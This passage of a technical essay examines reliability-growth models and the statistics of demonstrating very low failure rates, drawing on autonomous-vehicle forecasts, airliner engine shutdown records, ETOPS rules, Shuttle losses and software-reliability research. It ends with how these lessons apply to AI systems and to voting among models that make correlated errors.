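Perrone (2024), in *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines*, uses a version of Crow-AMSAA to forecast when automated vehicles will be in broad commercial use. Perrone, who runs a robotics company, predicts 2029 for industrial and mining vehicles, 2081 for robotaxis and 2253 for highway trucks. Using α for the growth rate, which Perrone calls β, the equation is

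deaths per mile after *R* miles of testing = *s* × *k* × *R*^(−α)

Here *s* is the average number of deaths in a fatal crash and *k* sets the starting level. Solving for the miles needed to reach a target rate gives

*R* = (*s* × *k* / target)^(1/α)

For trucks, Perrone sets *s* to 5, *k* to 0.0001, the target to one death per 100 million miles and α to 0.4. The quantity in brackets is then 50,000, and *R* is 559 billion miles. Perrone multiplies this by 0.4 because highways are simpler than city streets, and assumes a billion real and simulated test miles a year. At that rate, testing takes 224 years, and a final test, production and regulatory approval add about five more.

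Changing only the growth rate gives very different forecasts:

| Growth rate | Years of growth testing | Forecast for highway trucks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | about 1.8 million | over a million years away |
| 0.34 | about 26,000 | about the year 28,000 |
| 0.40 (Perrone's choice) | 224 | 2253 |
| 0.45 | 11 | 2040 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 2030 |

All these growth rates are within the historical range for hardware, and 0.34 is the average for systems tested by time or distance. Perrone used 0.4 for every type of vehicle and didn't estimate it from vehicle data. A growth rate of 0.5 moves the robotaxi forecast from 2081 to 2051, and most of the remaining wait is for faster onboard computers.

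The value of *k* is also an assumption. Perrone describes it as an initial failure rate, but in this equation it is the rate after one mile. The equation also counts miles from zero in 2024, although companies had already driven millions. Leaving out those earlier miles changes the forecast because a power law depends on total test time.

Extending one curve to fatal crashes is another weak point. Before the adjustment for highways, the truck equation implies about 9,300 deaths, real or simulated, before the fleet reaches its target. Developers can also learn from near misses and disengagements, but nobody has shown that fatal crashes would fall at the same rate as those more common events, or that developers learn as much from a simulated mile as from a real one. Perrone acknowledges that the truck result may mean the model is too conservative. The equation is useful for showing how sensitive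 such forecasts are to their uncertain inputs, but not for choosing a date.

### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla, has described progress in automated driving as a "march of nines". Going from 99 to 99.9 percent reliability adds a nine and cuts the failure rate tenfold. He says each added nine takes the same amount of work. This seems to conflict with a power law, in which every tenfold cut takes many times as much testing as the one before.

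The two are compatible if work isn't proportional to miles. In the Musa-Okumoto model, the failure rate falls by the same percentage after every failure. Suppose a car starts with one failure per 1,000 miles and each fix lowers the rate by about 2 percent. Each nine, a tenfold drop in the failure rate, then takes about 115 failures, but the miles needed grow from 450,000 for the first nine to 4.5 million for the second and 45 million for the third. If most of the work is investigating and fixing failures, each nine takes the same amount of work.

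With slopes below 1, the number of failures to investigate also grows:

| Slope | Extra miles for each nine, compared with the previous one | Extra failures, compared with the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Musa-Okumoto) | 10 times | the same |
| 0.75 | 22 times | 2.2 times |
| 0.5 | 100 times | 10 times |
| 0.34 | about 870 times | about 87 times |

At the average hardware slope of 0.34, the work per nine could stay constant only if the work of investigating each failure fell by a factor of about 87 with every nine, or if engineers could fix many related failures at once. Developers of neural networks have some scope to fix related failures together, because they can automate the search for similar cases and retrain on all of them.

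Each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of time, whatever the slope, if a fleet's total mileage grows exponentially. If total mileage doubled every year, a nine would take 3.3 years at a slope of 1, 6.6 years at 0.5 and 9.8 years at 0.34. If the fleet stopped growing, each nine would take longer than the last.

Constant work is also possible if developers keep changing the design, because a better network or sensor could provide part of each nine directly.

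The California data aren't enough to determine whether Karpathy is right. Cruise's fitted rate fell about fivefold over 154 disengagements, whereas Waymo had 224 over the same two years without a clear improvement. The number of failures alone therefore doesn't determine progress. Testing the claim would require records of engineering hours for each software version, which California's disengagement reports don't include.

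## How hardware reached very low failure rates, and what tests could prove

Suppose a machine has an MTBF of 100 hours after 1,000 hours of testing, and its engineers want to reach a billion hours, a ten-million-fold improvement. At a growth rate of 0.5, that takes 10^14 times as much testing, or 10^17 hours in total. A million copies running continuously would need 11 million years to complete the testing, and the engineers would have to investigate about 200 million failures. At 0.34, the average growth rate for hardware tested by time or distance, the total is about 10^23.6 hours. Most designs would reach their growth potential long before then.

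Test-analyze-fix on a single design therefore can't be how any machine reached one failure in a billion hours. The figure is best known from civil aviation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a US requirement of less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours for transport airplanes. They don't consider this unreasonable, because a critical system that just met the limit would still have about a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

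### Airliner engines since the 1950s

Engines have a good long record because airlines count both in-flight shutdowns and hours flown. DeSantis's *Engines Turn or Passengers Swim* (2013), a history of the rules for twin-engine flights over oceans, reports that airliners' piston engines failed about once every 4,000 flight hours in 1952. *Engine Failure During Takeoff*, from the aviation safety reference site SKYbrary, gives one shutdown every 2,500 hours for 1960s jets. In *Amendment to the Engine Monitoring Standards for Extended Diversion Time Operations* (2019), a working paper for ICAO, the UN aviation agency, China reported how two widely used engine families had improved since then. AirlineRatings' *How is a jet engine tested?* (2017) gives the lowest rate, for the GE90.

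| Engines | Shutdowns or failures per 1,000 hours | Average hours between them |
|---|---|---|
| Piston engines, 1952 | 0.25 | 4,000 |
| Jets, 1960s | 0.4 | 2,500 |
| CF6 jets, 1989 | 0.025 | 40,000 |
| CFM56 jets, 1999 | 0.008 | 125,000 |
| CF6 jets, 2019 | 0.005 | 200,000 |
| CFM56 jets, 2019 | 0.002 | 500,000 |
| GE90 jets, 2017 | 0.001 | 1,000,000 |

The early figures are rough. AirlineRatings puts the first jets at 0.9 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, more than twice SKYbrary's figure, and a shutdown isn't quite the same as a failure. A Boeing study described in AOPA's magazine column *Turbine Pilot* found that jets in service from 1959 to 1989 were ten times as reliable as the large piston engines of the 1950s. If the table is right, most of that advantage came after the jets' first few years in service.

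The engine shutdown rate fell 200-fold between the jets of the 1960s and the CFM56 of 2019. On a single growth curve with a slope of 0.5, that would have taken 40,000 times as many accumulated engine-hours, but the record starts and ends with different engine designs. The CF6 record is closer to a growth curve because it covers one family of engines. Its shutdown rate fell fivefold in 30 years, which would take 25 times the accumulated hours at the same slope.

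Even the GE90 shuts down once per million hours, a thousand times the rate of one per billion hours. No single engine has come near the lower rate, so airliners have to reach it by other means.

### What lowered the shutdown rate

No one has measured how much each cause contributed to this decline, but some of the causes are clear. Jet engines have far fewer moving parts than piston engines, and their parts rotate smoothly instead of pounding. Jet engines also removed the trade-off between power and reliability. More powerful piston engines failed more often, but the Boeing study found that a jet's power made no noticeable difference to its failure rate.

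Engineers also build in margins. US regulators required twin-engine airliners to climb with one engine stopped, so manufacturers had to fit engines much more powerful than normal flight needs. According to AirlineRatings, test crews pour 4.5 tons of water a minute into a running engine, and later fire three-quarters of a ton of hail at it in 30 seconds. An engine that survives this can withstand more than an ordinary storm.

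#### Repairs across the whole fleet

Since 1953, US rules have generally kept twin-engine airliners within an hour's flight of an airport. In 1985 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began granting longer limits to airlines and aircraft that met standards known as ETOPS. FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), which turned the program into a regulation, explains that the standards required an engine shutdown rate of about 0.05 per 1,000 engine-hours for flights up to two hours from an airport, and 0.02 for flights up to three hours away.

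The FAA calculates the rate over the latest 12 months, so it is closer to an instantaneous failure intensity than to Duane's cumulative one. The agency normally expected at least 250,000 engine-hours of experience before approval. An engine at the 0.02 limit would have had about five shutdowns in that time. That is too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the 90 percent interval runs from 0.008 to 0.042.

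Engineers therefore had to study the causes of shutdowns as well as count them. They investigated every shutdown and listed the changes needed to prevent another like it, and airlines had to make those changes before flying the longer routes. After approval, the manufacturers kept monitoring every engine of that type in the world, including those on short flights. If the worldwide shutdown rate rose above the limit, the FAA asked the manufacturers what they were doing about it and could make repairs compulsory or withdraw the approval.

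This is test-analyze-fix on a much larger scale than in a development program. A fleet of 100 twin-engine aircraft flying 10 hours a day accumulates 730,000 engine-hours a year. One bearing failure can lead to new inspections on thousands of engines, most of which benefit without having had the failure themselves.

The FAA had considered 0.02 the best rate the industry could achieve. After 1985 the rate fell to 0.01 or lower, which the FAA attributes to design improvements and aggressive maintenance under the program. Engines were already improving before the program began, so some of this gain might have happened without it.

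#### Inherited designs

Boeing wanted the 777 approved for long ocean flights as soon as it entered service, so it needed a different kind of evidence. The FAA agreed to consider the case without a service record. Boeing had to show that the new aircraft did not have the flaws of earlier ones, and to set up a system for finding and correcting problems before certification.

The original conditions also required a test of 1,000 flight cycles, according to FAA's *Special Conditions* (2003). That test alone couldn't have demonstrated the required reliability. Even if every flight had lasted ten hours, the two engines would have accumulated only 20,000 engine hours. With no shutdowns, the engineers could have been 95 percent confident only that the shutdown rate was below 0.15 per 1,000 engine hours, more than seven times the limit for three-hour flights. The rest of the case for reliability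 depended on what Boeing and its suppliers had learned from earlier aircraft.

That kind of evidence weakens when a design changes a lot. China complained in its paper that the newest engines had been approved for long flights at the same time as their basic certification, and had then suffered many shutdowns. It proposed collecting enough service data before granting that approval and making the shutdown limits ten times stricter. An analyst quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Are passenger jet engines hitting their technical limits?* (2019) blamed manufacturers' push for more thrust and efficiency for problems elsewhere in the engine. The long decline in shutdown rates is an average over many designs, and a new design can start well above that average.

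### Two engines and one fuel supply

A twin-engine aircraft is in serious danger only if it loses both engines. Suppose each engine shuts down at rate λ and the nearest airport is *h* hours away. Either engine can fail first, at a combined rate of 2λ, and the chance that the other fails before landing is about λ*h*. If the failures are independent,

rate of losing both engines = 2λ × λ*h* = 2λ²*h*

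| Shutdown rate per 1,000 engine-hours | Hours to an airport | Average flight hours per double failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (1952 piston engines) | 1 | 8 million |
| 0.05 (two-hour limit) | 2 | 100 million |
| 0.02 (three-hour limit) | 3 | about 420 million |
| 0.01 | 3 | about 1.7 billion |
| 0.002 (2019 CFM56) | 3 | about 42 billion |

Two engines that each fail once in 100,000 hours thus have a double failure less than once in a billion hours, and neither engine has to be tested for anywhere near that long. Halving each engine's failure rate, λ, cuts the double-failure rate by a factor of four.

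Shutdowns of one engine are still common across a large fleet. Defense Daily calculated that, at the 0.01 rate, an eight-hour twinjet flight has about a 1 in 6,200 chance of a shutdown, or roughly one a week across 1,000 such flights a day. In March 2003, an engine bearing failed on a United Airlines 777 flying between New Zealand and Los Angeles. The crew shut the engine down and flew on the other for 177 minutes before landing safely in Hawaii.

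DeSantis gives the same rate of double failures for piston engines as the table's first figure, one in 8 million hours. The exact match suggests that someone calculated the figure from the single-engine rate instead of counting double failures. Boeing's marketing for the three-engine 727 put the chance of two shutdowns at 1 in 7.7 million, but this covered only shutdowns "for independent causes".

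#### Causes that affect both engines

Better engines wouldn't have prevented two incidents in which twin-engine airliners ran out of fuel in flight. In July 1983, both engines of an Air Canada 767 stopped. A fuel gauge had failed before departure, so the ground crew measured the fuel with a dipstick and made a mistake converting the units. The aircraft took off with half the fuel it needed. The captain, an experienced glider pilot, landed it at a former air base after gliding for 15 minutes. In 2001, another airliner leaked its fuel over the Atlantic and also landed without power.

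A small share of common causes can cancel most of the benefit of redundancy. If each engine on a twin-engine aircraft shuts down 0.01 times per 1,000 hours, and 1 percent of those shutdowns have a cause that also stops the other engine, the aircraft loses both engines about once in 10 million hours. That is about 170 times as often as independent failures would stop both engines three hours from an airport. To keep the loss of both engines from common causes below one in a billion hours, fewer than 1 in 10,000 shutdowns could have a cause that affects both.

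Making the engines more reliable also helps less than before. A tenfold improvement in each engine's reliability cuts independent double failures a hundredfold but cuts common-cause failures just tenfold, and only if it applies to those causes too.

Engineers have to address shared causes of failure one by one. The FAA's 2007 rule requires a low-fuel warning while there is still enough fuel to reach an airport. It also limits work on both engines during the same maintenance visit, because a mechanic could make the same mistake twice. Aircraft on long flights over oceans must have at least three independent electrical generators.

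Engineers can never be certain that the list of causes is complete. Driscoll (2010), in *Murphy Was an Optimist*, warns that designers often rule out faults that occur far more frequently than the requirements allow. For example, a crack through a diode can turn it into a capacitor. This seems impossible on a circuit diagram, but cracks are among the most common physical failures. Designers rarely read about such cases because companies don't like to publish them.

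### Airliner accidents and Shuttle launches

According to DeSantis, the first two years of jet travel had one fatal accident for every 150,000 flights. Airlines now have fewer than one per million. Even one fatal accident in 10 million two-hour flights would equal 50 per billion flight hours. The one-in-a-billion requirement applies to particular catastrophic failures, not to the whole risk of flying, which also includes pilot error, weather and many other systems.

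Other dangerous events are much more frequent than one in a billion hours, so aircraft need more layers of protection. The FAA puts cargo and baggage fires at about one in 10 million flight hours. For uncontrolled fires to be rarer than one in a billion hours, the fire suppression system must fail in fewer than one fire in a hundred. Cabin pressure fails about as often as these fires start, or more often, and crews then rely on oxygen supplies and a descent to lower altitude.

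GE Aerospace's *Higher Calling* reports 0.04 engine-related events per million departures over five years. An aircraft with an engine made by the company or its partners takes off every two seconds, or almost 80 million times in five years, so the rate corresponds to about three events. The 0.04 rate is the manufacturer's own figure and depends on which events the company counts.

DeSantis concludes that no ocean flight has been lost to a danger that ETOPS was meant to address. That conclusion leaves out several crashes of twin-engine aircraft that happened during landing or that DeSantis attributes mainly to pilot error. The exclusions may be reasonable, but they were made after the crashes, just as the relevant failures in a hardware test are chosen after the failures occur.

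Rockets fly far less often than airliners. Two of the US Space Shuttle's 135 missions between 1981 and 2011 ended in the loss of the vehicle, a rate of about 1 in 68. With so few flights, the 90 percent confidence interval for that rate runs from about 1 in 380 to 1 in 21. Twin-engine airliners made more than 1,000 long ocean flights a day in 2004, exceeding the Shuttle's lifetime total every few hours.

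The Shuttle also had redundancy, with mixed results. In July 1985, faulty temperature sensors shut down one of its three main engines during the climb, but the crew reached orbit on the other two. Six months later, hot gas escaped through a joint in one of Challenger's booster rockets and destroyed the vehicle. The joint had two rubber seals so that the second could hold if the first failed, but cold weather had stiffened both.

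The 24 successful missions before Challenger could not have ruled out a loss rate as high as 1 in 9. Another 87 missions succeeded before Columbia was lost in 2003, after a piece of foam damaged its wing during launch. Engineers had redesigned the booster joint by then, but the foam was a separate failure mode.

### Three billion hours without a failure

Suppose engineers believe they have built a system that fails less than once in a billion hours. If its true failure rate is λ, the chance that it runs for *T* hours without failing is e^(−λ*T*). Rates that make this chance smaller than 5 percent are hard to reconcile with a perfect test, so the 95 percent upper bound comes from

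e^(−λ*T*) = 0.05

λ = ln 20 / *T* ≈ 3/*T*

Demonstrating a rate of one failure per billion hours therefore takes three billion hours of testing without a failure. One copy running continuously would need about 342,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years. If one failure occurred during the test, the requirement would rise to 4.7 billion hours.

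Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by a different method. They start with a probability distribution for the failure rate that represents almost complete ignorance, then update it with the test results. After *T* hours without a failure,

chance of no failure in the next *t* hours = *T* / (*T* + *t*)

A system that has run perfectly for 1,000 hours has only a 50 percent chance of running perfectly for another 1,000. To have an even chance of surviving the next billion hours, it must already have survived a billion. A stronger initial belief in the system would reduce the testing needed, but most of the confidence would then come from that belief. In one example, engineers who test for only 1,000 hours and want an even chance of the system lasting a million must practically start out believing that it will.

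In the 1987 report to NASA, Miller also warned that even a huge test might not be enough, because factors that were once negligible become crucial at very low failure rates. The engineers would need to know exactly how people will use the system and how it will interact with everything around it. If the target is one failure in a billion hours, and the system always fails in conditions that the test left out but that occur in one hour in 10 million, it will fail 100 times too often even if it did well in the test. Miller knew of no way to assure a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours.

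### Why growth models and extra versions don't solve the problem

Growth models may not save much test time, even though engineers could extend the curve instead of waiting for failures. Littlewood and Strigini give the record of a military command and control program. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total running time increased from 6,380 to 74,364 units, while the estimated mean time to the next failure increased from 289 to 1,054. These figures imply a growth rate of 0.53, at the top of the range for hardware tested by time or distance. At that rate, a further tenfold increase in the mean time would take about 79 times as much total running time.

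Very rare faults can matter when a system has many of them. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of operation. A hundred such faults would together cause an error about every 50 years, more than 2,000 times the rate of one per billion hours. Each fix would need another long run to show that it hadn't added a worse fault.

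In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli worked through the extrapolation for six experimental programs at NASA. They assumed that every fix divides the failure probability by the same factor, which is much more favourable than Duane's model. For the first program, that factor was about four, and six fixes had brought the chance of failure to 0.00077 per input.

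The target was one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. At ten inputs a second, the failure probability per input could be at most 2.8 × 10^−15. The model predicted that the first program would reach this target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Butler and Finelli also considered a slower system, with one input a minute and a limit of one failure in a billion hours. Even if engineers could test it a thousand times faster than real time, they would need 19 to 66 years to find the last bug.

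#### Several programs for the same job

Separate teams can write different versions of a program, and the system can use the output that most versions agree on. If each of three versions fails once in a million executions and their failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail on the same execution is about three in a trillion. At one execution a second, the system fails about once in 93 million hours.

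Butler and Finelli calculate that if the versions don't fail independently, the system's chance of failing in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1 percent. Testing each version separately doesn't narrow this range. Engineers have to measure how often the versions fail together, and at very low failure rates that takes as long as testing the whole system.

In an experiment, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of 0.07 percent of the inputs, and their failures coincided much more often than independent failures would have. Later experiments confirmed the result. Two teams may make similar mistakes, but even if they don't, some inputs are harder than others. An input that makes one version fail is probably a hard one, so another version is more likely to fail on it too.

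Voting can still help. Littlewood and Strigini say that in experiments it increased reliability, though by much less than if the versions failed independently. Miller's report describes a theory in which very different development methods could even make the versions' failures negatively correlated. Confirming this for a particular system at one failure in a billion hours would take an impractically long test.

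### Arguments that need less testing

A good record with similar products can justify some confidence before testing starts. Suppose a company has used the same method on *n* projects and every product met its target. If the company began with no opinion about the method, the probability that the next product succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For ten projects that is 92 percent, which leaves a 1 in 12 chance of failure. The calculation assumes that the next project is like the others, and software engineers have no accepted way to measure that similarity.

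Evidence of reliability is stronger when a new design makes only small changes to an existing one. Littlewood and Strigini describe how a product with ordinary reliability could become very reliable through a series of improvements to its weakest parts, each followed by years of service. The engine record partly fits this description. The method depends on knowing how the parts affect one another, because strengthening one part of a structure can move the strain to another.

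Formal proof doesn't require waiting for failures. A mathematician or a computer can prove that a program meets its specification for every possible input. But the proof relies on a description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Bridge engineers allow for errors in their model by adding extra strength. Software engineers often can't do the same, because software often has no single measure of stress to which they could add a margin.

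#### A simple backup that may be perfect

One structural argument gets more from a proof. The main system is complicated and sometimes fails, while a backup is simple enough that it may contain no faults at all. Suppose the main system fails on 1 in 10,000 demands and experts put the chance that the backup has any fault at 1 in 1,000. Both can fail together only if the backup has a fault, so the chance of a joint failure is at most

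1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 10 million

This multiplication is valid even if both systems fail on the same inputs. Whether the backup contains a fault doesn't depend on the next input, and the calculation assumes the worst case, in which a faulty backup fails whenever the main system does. The experts' two estimates must still be sound, and an error in a shared specification could undermine both. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), a review of the debate after 20 years, cites work by Littlewood and Rushby on systems of this kind.

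#### Conservative Bayesian methods

A belief that a program may be perfect can also make a failure-free test more informative. Suppose experts are 90 percent sure that a program has no dangerous faults but won't guess how often it fails if it has some. A conservative Bayesian method assumes the failure rate that makes the forecast worst. Let *x* be the chance that a faulty program survives a period of testing. After one failure-free period,

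chance of failure in the next equal period = 0.1*x*(1 − *x*) / (0.9 + 0.1*x*)

The largest possible value is 2.6 percent, when *x* is about 0.49. Starting from ignorance gave a chance of 50 percent. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, the 2019 study of Waymo's disengagements, also uses conservative Bayesian methods.

The result depends mostly on the 90 percent belief that the program is perfect. That belief would meet even the earlier fleet target without any test, because a program with a 90 percent chance of being perfect has at most a 10 percent chance of ever failing. But if the program does have a fault, its failure rate could be far above one in a billion hours. To justify the belief, experts would need evidence that nine out of ten programs developed and checked in the same way are perfect. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that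 nobody was collecting such evidence, including how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false.

They also rejected a common reading of their 1993 paper, that software can never be shown to fail less often than once in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and the evidence. For example, cheaper computers make very long simulated tests possible, but engineers must then ask whether the simulator is accurate and would detect a failure. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) similarly argues that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case but probably isn't practical in every case.

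Another solution is to rely less on the software. British guidelines for nuclear plants, as Littlewood and Strigini described them in 1993, never let designers assume that safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needs better protection must add a separate safety system.

### What carries over to learned systems

Pan and colleagues argue that most reliability engineering methods still apply to AI systems, including failure mode analysis, accelerated testing, and a continuing cycle of reporting and correcting failures. That cycle is what worked for airliner engines, but most AI failure records lack the exposure data it requires.

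Using a separate safety system also carries over to AI. Pan and colleagues recommend giving an AI agent no more authority than an untrusted computer account, with independent checks that it can't switch off. Such a check can be an ordinary program that blocks payments above a limit or keeps a robot out of a marked area. The program may be simple enough to prove correct, so the argument for a possibly perfect backup could apply. The argument doesn't help when danger is hard to recognise, such as when deciding whether a shape in the road is a child.

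Engineers usually can't argue that the neural network itself is free of faults. A classifier that mislabels 1 percent of its test images certainly has faults, however long it then runs without failure. Evidence from earlier versions is also weaker for a network, because retraining can change all its parameters at once, whereas an engine maker can keep a proven bearing in a new engine.

#### When models make the same mistakes

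Developers can run several models on the same task and take a majority vote. The benefit depends on whether the models fail on the same inputs. Suppose three models each answer 1 percent of yes-or-no questions incorrectly. The table compares three ways those errors could be distributed, assuming the models err independently on any given question.

| Where each model's errors fall | Error rate of one model | Error rate of the majority |
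|---|---|---|
| Evenly across all questions | 1% | 0.03% |
| On the hardest 10% of questions, one in ten wrong | 1% | 0.28% |
| On the hardest 2% of questions, half wrong | 1% | 1% |

In the last row, voting gives no improvement because each model is guessing on the hard questions, and a majority of three guesses is wrong as often as one guess. Each model's average error rate is the same in every row, so you can't tell from it how much voting will help.

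Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built from the same model often failed together, and they warn against multiplying the agents' separate reliabilities. Different models can also share weaknesses if their developers train them on similar data. In the extreme case of the memorising learner, three copies trained on the same examples would all fail on exactly the patterns missing from those examples, so a vote among them would change nothing. Training each copy on different examples would help, but patterns that are rare everywhere would still be missing from most of the training sets.

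A different kind of check is likely to help more than another similar model. For a car, that could mean a radar-based emergency brake alongside a network that interprets camera images. The two could still share a power supply or a mistaken assumption about how people cross the road, so engineers would have to look for common causes of failure, as they do for aircraft.

Learned systems have one advantage over airliners in collecting evidence, because developers can run huge numbers of identical copies. A million copies running continuously would accumulate three billion hours in about four months. If there were no failures, and any failure would reliably have been noticed, that would be enough for the 3/*T* bound under the conditions in which people had used the copies. But in ordinary service, users would bear the risk while the evidence accumulated, and an update to the model could restart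 the count.
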